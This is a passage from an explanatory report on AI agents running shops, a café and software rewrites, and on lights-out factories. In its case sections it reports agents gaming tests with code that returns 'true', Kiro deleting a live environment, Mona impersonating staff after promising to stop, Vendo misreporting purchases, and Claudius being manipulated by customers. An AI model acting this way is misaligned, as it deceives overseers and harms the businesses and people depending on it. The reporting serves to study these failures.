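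Repeated checking can make work worse. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes an experiment by the startup TryAI in which four models each copied two famous paintings using simulated drawing tools. A model could stop at any point, compare its drawing with the original and decide what to fix. In all eight runs, the final drawing scored lower than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached its best score on the Mona Lisa at about its fifth review, then made the drawing worse over the next 17. This was a small experiment on an unusual task, but the same behavior would be expensive in a machine shop, where metal that has been cut away can't be restored.

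### When self-checking works

Self-checking works best when a sensor, test or measurement checks the result independently of the model. The simulated inspection station did this when it contradicted the false success signal. A probe can do the same for a lathe. If tool wear makes the parts slightly thicker, the controller can adjust the cut and measure the next part to check whether the correction worked.

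OpenAI's figures for its own research agents fit this pattern. The company estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, and 25% of tasks that involve writing the software that runs finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A training run gives an agent a steady stream of numbers to check, but the tasks differ in other ways too, so better feedback may explain only part of the gap. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can still need a lot of human correction.

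An error signal has to affect what the machine does next. The models copying paintings could look at the originals but went on making their drawings worse. If a program had kept the version with the highest similarity score, no run would have ended below its best.

A simple rule can also determine when to stop. In the simulated factory, a counter that alerted a person after three failed inspections at the same station would have cut short the orchestrator's 17-minute loops. The right limit isn't obvious because the orchestrator sometimes succeeded only after more than 200 commands. A low limit would call a person for faults the agents could have handled, while a high one would waste time and material.

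Measurements can miss errors because they cover only what someone chose to measure. A part can match its drawing when the drawing is wrong, and a stuck sensor can show a full tank when the tank is empty. Adding another AI agent doesn't necessarily help, because the two may share the same faults. This applies even when the second agent acts as a manager, as in one AI-run shop.

Agents may also have to solve the same problem again and again. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. A plant can partly compensate by recording each fault and its remedy for the agent to read. But some faults need a permanent fix, like the rare ones that Dan Hogge's shop had to remove before its machines could run at night. If an agent cleared the same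 faults every night without removing their causes, the lathes would keep running, but the shop would lose some production each time.

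## Case reports of AI agents in charge of shops and software projects

Köhle and colleagues chose every fault in their simulated factory before the agents started work. An AI agent in charge of a real business may face problems that nobody chose in advance, such as a late employee, a supplier who stops replying or a customer who lies. The evidence on how agents cope with such problems comes from case reports.

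A case report can show that a failure or a success is possible, but not how common it is. A report of an AI manager that lost track of its own staff handbook would read the same whether this happens to half of such managers or to one in fifty. Published cases are also unrepresentative, because newspapers like to write about failures, such as a shop that orders too many candles, and software companies like to write about projects that worked.

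Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools, was involved in all the best-documented shops. The company benefits from the attention, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for its San Francisco shop except marketing. But Andon Labs has been frank about failures. It wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves" and that none had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly.

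### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The worst weeks were in April and May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

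For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links to collect money before ordering anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before each purchase.

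Two more agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

The business largely stopped losing money from week to week, and The Decoder reports that steady weekly profits began in October. By then the business also had machines in New York and London. People at Andon Labs and Anthropic kept the fridges stocked, work that an ordinary shop would have to pay for out of its profit.

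### Why procedures helped more than a manager

After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash turned down only a little over a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Because a refund returns the full price, the extra refunds offset some of the money saved on discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

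Cash had other faults as a manager. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

The two agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic blames for their shared blind spots. Clothius worked out better, probably because it had a separate job and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

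Anthropic found that procedures made much more difference than Cash did. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions made it research both before answering. The quoted prices and delivery times went up, but they became realistic. A supplier's price list was probably a better check than Cash because it came from outside the model.

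Anthropic didn't test the changes one at a time, so this ranking is its judgement. The models had also improved, and the customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had grown tired of pressing for deals.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, with no evidence, that a vote had made a colleague, Mihir, chief executive. People had to step in each time. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters set out to trick the agent in their newsroom and got it to give away its whole stock.

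By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that agents had become harder to fool. But with dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the supplies arrived just in time.

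### Andon Market

A boutique is harder to run than a vending machine because it needs staff. In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave an agent called Luna a debit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Opus 4.8 by August. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna found contractors and painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired shop staff at $22 to $24 an hour.

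The shop, Andon Market, opened in April, selling books, games, honey and many candles. Luna charged $28 for a mug with the shop's logo and $14 for a handful of pistachios. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the book normally sells for $25, according to etailment, a German retail publication. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise.

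SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and that later in April its mistakes closed the shop for three days. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* recounts that Luna approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left the shop with no staff. Avoiding these mistakes is simpler than scheduling a job shop, since a few lines of code could check that someone is assigned to every opening hour.

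The best-known failure was that Luna never enforced its own rule on lateness. It had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna sent reminders and arranged extra training.

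Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about the employee's suitability, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

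Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the employee, while weaker ones hesitated more. This is evidence that the verdict wasn't specific to one model. The decision was easy, though, because the rule was clear and the employee's record was bad. Luna's main failure was failing to identify that a decision was needed. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Petersson calls this a persistent weakness of agents, which often don't act without a direct prompt. This weakness is more serious than leniency for unattended production, because nobody is there to prompt the agent.

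### The shop's accounts

After five months the account held $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. According to etailment, revenue was about $20,000 and the AI cost about the same, so the shop's revenue would barely have covered the AI.

The bank balance fell by about $38,800, but the true loss is almost certainly larger. Even if all the revenue went into the account, no more than about $58,800 came out. Five months' rent and the AI fees add up to $57,500, which would leave about $1,300 for wages, stock and decorating. That couldn't cover the wages of several employees, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately.

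Revenue of $20,000 in five months is about $130 a day, less than the $176 it costs to employ one person for eight hours at $22 an hour. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

### When people stepped in

Petersson has described Luna as having "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but accounts of the shop show that people at Andon Labs handled more than the lease.

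- They signed the lease and helped with permits before the shop opened.
- They approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.
- They are the legal employer of the staff, and they sort out pay when Luna cancels a shift.
- They deal with broken software. A post under the agent's name, Luna, in *On Running a Real Business*, describes most daily decisions as its own but mentions turning to its human "Board" when a checkout tool failed.
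- They discussed weekend staffing with Luna after it had scheduled too few people for the busiest hours, and Luna changed the roster.
- They intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.
- They prompted the review of the late employee, checked the result and carried out the dismissal.

The shop's employees also filled some of the gaps. One of them, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgot things.

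The shop fails the removal test immediately because Luna can't unlock the door. Removing only the human managers would be a more informative test. The shop would probably still open on most days, because ordering, pricing and messages to staff mostly went ahead without the managers. But it would still employ someone who was late for three out of four shifts, and it would probably break an employment law eventually.

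### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, with a budget of just over $21,000. Mona handled much of the setup well. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, and hired baristas. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

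Some of these successes look less impressive in detail. Many Swedish services require BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't ask for BankID, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. People had to handle business registration and tax filings. For the outdoor seating, Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for corrections. Mona also emailed officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee. When the company objected, it promised to stop, but it soon used another employee's name.

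Mona, the cafe's AI agent, bought stock badly. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and, for a kitchen with no stove, 120 eggs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly. Canned tomatoes cut waste but make worse sandwiches. An agent that pursues one measurable goal, such as less spoilage, can damage another that it isn't measuring.

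On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. She explained that the agent loses track of earlier orders once they drop out of the window.

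The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By November, sales had fallen to fewer than ten on most days, and on many days running the agent cost at least as much as customers spent (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

### Half a million lines in eleven days

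AI agents have done much better in charge of some large software projects. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun, so it had a reason to want the project to succeed and to publicise the result.

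The engineer can't have reviewed this work in the usual way. If the new version was about as long as the old one, Claude produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading all of it in eight-hour days would mean reading 1.7 lines every second without a break.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months to build. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

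In *Software Factories and the Agentic Moment* (2026), StrongDM, a company that makes software for controlling access to computer systems, describes a small team whose rules forbid its members to write or review code.

### How tests replace the reviewer

Programmers normally read each other's changes before accepting them. Automated tests do part of this job by running the program and checking that it does what it should. When an agent's change fails a test, the agent gets an error message that often points to the faulty line. It then tries again, without a person having to read the code, until every test passes.

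A rewrite suits this method particularly well because the old program already defines the correct behavior. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript programs, so they can run on both the Zig and Rust versions. People wrote many of them before the port began, so a misunderstanding by the porting agent wouldn't automatically appear in the tests too.

New software has no old version to compare with, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests may make the same mistake in each. It may also write code that passes a test without doing the job. StrongDM found that agents sometimes wrote code that simply returned "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. In response, the company tested the code against descriptions of what users should be able to do, which it calls scenarios, and hid them from the agents that write the code. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira,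 so that agents could run thousands of trials without affecting real accounts. A language model judges many of the results, so there is still some risk that the judge and the coding agent make the same mistake.

Tests also miss errors in code they don't run. If tests ran 90% of a 535,000-line program, more than 50,000 lines would reach users untested.

People still make important decisions in all three projects. Somebody decided that Bun should be written in Rust, and somebody at GitHub judged that a rewrite was worth $120,000. At StrongDM, people decide what the software is for and what counts as a satisfied user. Engineers also decide what an agent may access or change once the code is in use.

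### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage followed a decision by engineers to let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon blamed user error rather than AI. It said an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with an ordinary tool or by hand. Afterwards, it required a second person to review access to live systems.

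The two accounts are compatible. A person gave the agent too much power, and the agent used it in a way that few experienced engineers would have chosen. Amazon responded by restoring human review before such actions, because deleting a live system takes effect immediately. A company can let tests replace the reviewer when an agent writes code, since a bad version does no harm until somebody releases it.

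### Why the software projects went better

The most obvious difference between the software projects and the shops is that software gets quick feedback that a machine can check. A test can catch a bad change within minutes, while it may take weeks to find out that a shop's price was wrong. Suppose a café makes ten sales a day and a price rise would cut that to eight. Because daily sales vary by chance, the café would need about 18 days at each price before the gap was twice its typical random error. By then the weather or the season may have changed too.

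Feedback also helps agents during training. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because tests score the attempts automatically, but they can't do this with real shops. Training may even have made the models worse at running them. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from training to be helpful, and Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

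Weak demand is a plausible alternative explanation for the losses. The founders of Andon Labs chose the expensive street and left off price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices over a telephone. They told reporters that they didn't expect the shop to make much money. There was no similar shop run by a human manager for comparison, and many human-run boutiques and cafés lose money. The office vending machines, which had captive customers and involved simpler work, made a profit.

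Luna chose the stock and the prices, though, so it was partly responsible for the weak demand. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) called the range bizarre and boring, and predicted that most revenue would come from tourists interested in AI. Weak demand also can't explain the empty rosters, the lost handbook or the eggs, which would have been mistakes in a busy shop too.

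Slow feedback doesn't explain those mistakes either. The information was available, and a program could have counted late arrivals or compared a grocery order with the kitchen's equipment in less than a second, but nobody had built one. An agent that joins a software project starts with the tests, version histories and ways to undo changes that programmers have developed over decades. The code repository also preserves the current state of the work, so an agent that loses track can read it again. Mona apparently had no equally reliable record of its past orders.

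The quality of the supervision also differed. Andon Labs tried to interfere as little as possible, while an expert with a clear goal supervised the Bun port. The published successes probably make AI agents look better at software projects than they are, because a company whose rewrite fails after three months has little reason to publish an account of it.

Quick feedback therefore seems to explain a good part of the difference, but mainly where someone has turned it into a check that the agent can't ignore. Project Vend supports this, since Claudius improved once its instructions forced it to look up costs. A factory already has many such checks for parts, because a gauge can measure a shaft in seconds. It has far fewer for the work that Luna and Mona did badly, such as judging how much material to order or noticing that a worker has stopped turning up on time.

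## Factories that run for long periods with nobody on the floor

Gauges make it possible to leave a machining cell alone overnight, as long as people prepare it during the day. A cell of this kind usually has one or more machine tools, a rack of pallets, and a shuttle or robot that moves the pallets. A typical night goes like this:

1. Before going home, workers clamp unfinished parts onto the pallets, fill the tool magazine and top up the cutting fluid. They include duplicates of the tools that wear fastest, known as sister tools.
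2. The controller sends a pallet to a machine and loads the program for that part.
3. The machine changes its own tools. It keeps count of how long each one has been cutting and switches to a sister tool before the first wears out.
4. A probe measures the part, and the controller adjusts the next cut if the size has drifted.
5. If a reading goes outside its limits, the machine stops. A simple cell then waits for morning, while a better one sets the pallet aside and fetches the next.
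6. In the morning, people unload the finished parts, look at the rejected ones, clear out the metal chips, replace worn tools and fill the pallets again.

An unattended run ends when the first thing it needs runs out. Suppose a cell has twelve pallets that take 75 minutes each, enough to last from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. One drill cuts for 24 minutes on every pallet and wears out after two hours of cutting. With a single drill, the run ends after five pallets, at 11:15 p.m., and adding more pallets wouldn't extend it. The cell needs three drills to run until 8 a.m.

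How a cell responds to a fault matters just as much. If a tool breaks on the fourth of twelve pallets, a cell that stops loses nine pallets of work, while one that can move on to the next pallet loses only one.

Running machines unattended can also leave a backlog for staff. At VDL Technics, a Dutch metalworking firm, staff work only by day. Before 2021, the firm's laser cutters did a combined total of about 150 hours of cutting over a weekend, according to TRUMPF, which makes the machines. Workers then needed 125 to 150 hours to remove and store the finished parts, which used up the time saved by fast cutting. The firm has since bought cutters that unload and sort the parts themselves.

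### From a weekend to a month

Running for a month takes much more preparation. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) describes a lathe with a robot loader at the British plant of Mazak, a Japanese machine-tool maker. The plant aimed to run it for 720 hours, or 30 days, without an operator. Dave Simkin, who was in charge of machining there, said that 720 hours "runs off the lips quite easily" until one lists everything that has to last that long. His list included cutting fluid, duplicate ("sister") tools and changes of chuck jaws, the clamps that hold a part in the lathe and have to match its diameter.

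Mazak also changed the product to suit the robot. Its engineers redesigned castings to remove flat faces, so that the robot could pick them up whichever way round they lay. Some castings had to keep their slots, so Mazak gave the robot a camera and its own light source for those. Parts with deep holes, where chips might get stuck, went to a second lathe with an operator.

The cell made about 300 parts a month, or one every 2.4 hours. This slow pace makes a long run much easier because there are fewer cycles in which something can fail. To have a 95% chance of finishing 300 cycles without help, the cell must average no more than one unrecovered failure in about 5,800 cycles. A robot with a 30-second cycle has to be more than twenty times as reliable to get through a 60-hour weekend with the same odds. The 720-hour run was still a target, and Simkin said the plant would need a period of assessment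 while it worked towards it.

Most documented runs are shorter. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) presents a case study of a system that machined parts for 72 hours with nobody there. The trade magazine Seisanzai Japan (2019) gave the same maximum for a new machine-tool plant, where workers make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized ones at night. The technology improved a great deal between the two reports, so the 72-hour figure probably has more to do with work schedules. It is long enough to cover a weekend, and staff return on Monday.

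### Four plants with "no workers"

Articles about factories without people tend to mention the same few plants. The evidence from company pages and reporters' visits is more mixed than the headlines suggest.

| Plant | Product | Unattended period | People who remain | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Robots, motors, machine tools | Nights and weekends, by its own account; up to 30 days in the press | Total not given | Some assembly, maintenance, programming, redesign |
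| Philips, Drachten | Electric shavers | None given | Several dozen per shift in 2012 | Supervision, quality audits, repairs, changeover |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | Smartphones | None given | 220 for one line | Loading components, cleaning lenses, dealing with faults |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Lathe beds | Runs day and night | At least one inspector at night | Watching the machines' data |

Many articles say that FANUC's factories run unattended for 30 days, usually without giving details. Machine Design's *Barely There* attributes the figure to "one estimate", which also puts the factory's output at 50 robots every 24 hours. At that rate, a 30-day run would need parts for 1,500 robots on hand or arriving automatically. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes only long hours of unmanned machining, "including nights and weekends", and has workers and collaborative robots assembling spindles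 and heavy machine parts together. Some of FANUC's lines may well have run unattended for a month, but the company as a whole still uses people to build its products.

Industrial Automation India's *FANUC* (2026) says that FANUC's factories largely don't need lighting, heating or walkways for people. FANUC's own description of its Tsukuba plant doesn't fit this well, since it mentions controlling the temperature to protect workers from heatstroke. Even in Industrial Automation India's enthusiastic account, people still do the programming, preventive maintenance and high-level supervision.

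*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a visit to a FANUC factory at the foot of Mount Fuji, where rows of machines ran with nobody beside them. The visitors saw a single worker far down one row, carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, and they all turned to stare. FANUC had opened the plant to thousands of customers that week, so it may have looked emptier or tidier than usual. But cleaning and lubrication are the kind of work one would expect people to still do in an automated factory.

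FANUC has since automated more of this upkeep. According to its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, the plant FANUC opened in June 2024 automatically supplies cutting fluid and changes chuck jaws, two of the three items on Simkin's 2008 list.

### How many people Philips needs

Philips makes shavers in Drachten, the Netherlands, with 128 robot arms. La Gaceta, an Argentine newspaper, reports that the plant needs only nine people. They audit finished shavers, step in when a robot fails, and reprogram the lines when Philips launches a new model.

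Markoff (2012), a reporter who visited the plant, gives a higher figure in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*. He counted several dozen workers per shift, with three shifts a day all year round. That was about a tenth of the workforce at Philips's shaver plant in Zhuhai, China. The robot arms worked so fast that Philips kept them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* gives a third figure, 1,500 employees, for a site that made close to eight million shavers a year and also housed a research centre.

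All three numbers could be right if they count different groups. Nine people may check the finished shavers, several dozen may work around the lines, and 1,500 may work at the whole site, including those who design new shavers. Companies that want to look futuristic and newspapers that want a good story are likely to cite the smallest number.

The lines also depend on the product staying the same. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, from a European association for manufacturing research, reports that each line handles between one and three very similar variants. The robots are flexible, but the measures that keep the process stable fix the order of the steps and allow only small differences in the shape of the parts.

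### Xiaomi's phone factory

New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reports that no humans work on the production lines of Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing. The article's picture caption makes a narrower claim, that all "key" processes are automatic.

Reporters who have since seen the factory describe many people working there. *ONE SMARTPHONE EVERY SIX SECONDS* (Chiang, 2025) quotes a Xiaomi manager who put the automation rate at 81%. *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (Schmidt) reports that one line needs 220 employees. Their work includes cleaning camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when the system raises an alarm. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) adds that people load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move finished phones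 to the packaging equipment.

Making a phone takes more than 200 steps. If the 81% automation figure is a share of steps, people still do about 40 of them, and the line stops without them. Xiaomi hosted the visits and supplied most of the figures, but it has an interest in looking automated, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many people it employs.

The line still saves a lot of labour. According to Schmidt, it makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needs 450 people to make 300 an hour. If everyone is on duty at once, labour per phone falls from 90 minutes to 22. Changing the line over to a new model takes ten hours, down from a week.

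The factory's reported capacity of about 10 million phones a year is harder to reconcile with the claim that its eleven lines run around the clock. Two lines each making 600 phones an hour without a break would exceed that capacity. Most of the lines must therefore stand idle much of the time, run more slowly, or do only part of the job. La Gaceta repeats a figure of one phone every second, which would come to more than 31 million a year.

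### A night shift in Shenyang

Shenyang Machine Tool, an old Chinese manufacturer, has turned three of its workshops into what it calls dark factories. When Xinhua reporters visited one at ten in the evening in September 2026, they saw almost nobody. Automatic vehicles carried castings to more than ten large gantry machining centres, whose frames span the part. Before the change, one person looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A manager said productivity had since risen by 50%.

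In November, Xinhua described a room beside the same kind of production line, where a night-shift inspector watched screens showing temperatures, spindle readings and the positions of parts. This still counts as lights-out production because nobody is on the floor. But the inspector is on the loop, as Greenwald was when he checked his camera from the beach, and can reach the machine within a minute or two.

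Many plants need somebody in that room because their software can report a problem but not fix it. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, points out that much of what firms install as digital twins consists of dashboards that cannot control the equipment. Shenyang's system also uses cameras to detect people smoking, which suggests that people are still present in the plant.

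### Twenty-two years of redesign

The engineers who work out why a plant last stopped matter most to its long runs, though they may not be there during the run itself. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives an unusually candid history of a factory that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. FANUC first tried to automate the whole process in 2000, but the robots handled parts inefficiently and the line kept stopping for minor reasons.

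For a second building, in 2011, the engineers changed the layout, put buffers between the stations and gave the robots cameras. For the third, in 2016, they added extra inspections of bends and welds. In 2022 they started up a rebuilt version of the first building. It has wireless devices, because cables had caused trouble, and equipment that cleans the bending dies automatically. Its capacity is 40% higher than the third building's. Even after 22 years, FANUC does not promise to run the plant without staff, and its stated goal is long hours "with minimal staff".

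Dan Hogge's shop did much the same when it spent six months tracking down rare faults. Each fix came from a person and made the next run longer. A plant that changed its product every few months would have to redo much of this work.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla tried to automate quickly. In 2012, Markoff saw as many as eight robots working around a car at once in its California factory, some of them switching between welding, riveting, bonding and installing parts. For the Model 3, its first mass-market car, Elon Musk wanted to automate far more of final assembly, where workers fit parts into the painted body. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but built a total of 2,425 in the last three months of that year.

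In an April 2018 interview with CBS, Musk said Tesla had installed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" to bring parts to the line. It didn't work, and the company removed it. Musk also agreed that robots had slowed production. On Twitter, he wrote that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his own mistake.

On an earnings call the next month, Musk gave the more specific example of a robot with a vision system that Tesla had built to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. The robot was bad at picking up what Musk called "fluff", which people handle easily. Somebody eventually asked what the mats were for. Tesla tested cars with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and dropped the part.

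Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s a week at the end of June 2018, with help from an extra assembly line that was housed in a large tent and relied much more on manual work. Tesla kept the welding robots in the body shop. In a 2021 interview with the YouTuber Tim Dodd, Musk said automation should come last, after engineers have questioned each requirement, removed unnecessary parts, simplified the rest and made the process faster. He said Tesla had done these steps in the wrong order with the Model 3.

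Tesla's case is good evidence that a company with plenty of money and motivation can make production slower by adding robots. It doesn't show that nobody could automate final assembly. It is a single case, much else was going wrong at the time, including delays in making the batteries, and Tesla was trying to do in months, with a new car, what took FANUC decades with a metal cabinet. The failure with the mats should also have been less surprising, because Markoff's 2012 article had listed placing fibreglass panels in cars among the jobs robots still couldn't do.

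### Parts that bend

Robots are well suited to welding car bodies because the steel panels are stiff and nearly identical from car to car, and a fixture holds them in place. Robots also do most of the painting. They start to have difficulty at final assembly.

Vezess, a Hungarian motoring site, summarises a report by Automotive News Europe that carmakers have automated every step except installing wiring harnesses and fitting the interior. This must mean that each of the other steps is automated in at least one factory, since people still load nuts at Xiaomi's car factory. The two exceptions are plausible because a wiring harness is a bundle of cables, often with dozens of branches, that workers thread through the body and plug in at each end, and interior trim includes carpets, roof linings and flexible panels that clip into place.

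Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a stiff part, and once a camera has measured them, a robot can locate every edge and hole. A cable, however, can bend differently at every point along its length, and its shape changes as soon as the robot picks it up. Pulling one branch moves the others. The socket may be behind a panel where no camera can see it, and a worker can tell that the plug has gone in by feeling it click. The wiring also varies with what customers order, since a car with heated seats needs different wiring from one without.

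Robots have similar trouble with hoses. Bran Ferren, a roboticist, told Markoff that people are good at working out how to wiggle a radiator in or slip a hose on. At a solar-panel factory in California, Markoff found robots doing nearly all the precise work while people trimmed excess material and threaded wires.

Robots can handle wires if engineers tightly control the wires' properties. In Drachten, one of Philips's arms repeatedly puts three bends in a pair of connector wires and slips them into tiny holes, but those wires are short, stiff enough to keep their shape, and always the same. Carmakers could bring the harness closer to this by redesigning it, for example as several short, stiff sections. Vezess likewise notes that automating the last steps would mean rethinking the car's structure and how it is made. Learning robots may provide another route, since some can already adjust a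 flexible panel that doesn't fit at first.

### Five million robots

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China. Electronics makers in China installed 96,400, the car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to federation figures reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

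These figures measure how much automation factories buy, but not how autonomously they run. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose arm that can move along three or more axes. A welding arm that repeats one path all day beside a crew of fifty counts the same as an arm that loads a lathe alone all weekend. Lathes and bar feeders don't count. Precision Tool uses bar feeders to keep its six machines cutting overnight, so a shop like it could run unattended for most of the week and add nothing to the total.

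China's official grades for "smart factories" are also a poor guide to whether a plant runs with nobody on the floor. By September 2026 the country had more than 500 plants at the "excellence" level, according to Xinhua. Shenyang Machine Tool is one of them, but its inspector works in the room next door.

More useful statistics would be how many hours a plant ran with nobody on the floor and how many times somebody had to come in. No such figures exist for the world's factories.

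### What cost decides

Philips provides the clearest evidence that cost often sets the limit. In 2012 it made shavers with robots in Drachten, the Netherlands, while employing hundreds of people to make shavers by hand in Zhuhai, China. The products were not identical, but Binne Visser, who managed the Dutch line, told Markoff that its machines could make any consumer device in the world.

The trade magazine *Assembly* likewise concludes that, for lights-out plants in general, the technology often exists but the business case does not, especially for assembly. Singh argues that companies with predictable demand recover the cost of the sensors, automatic inspection and chip handling, while shops with short runs rarely do. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* recommends that firms with many product variants choose a "lights-sparse" plant, in which only some areas run without people. Siemens sells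 software for such plants, so it has an interest in promoting partial automation, but its advice fits what companies do.

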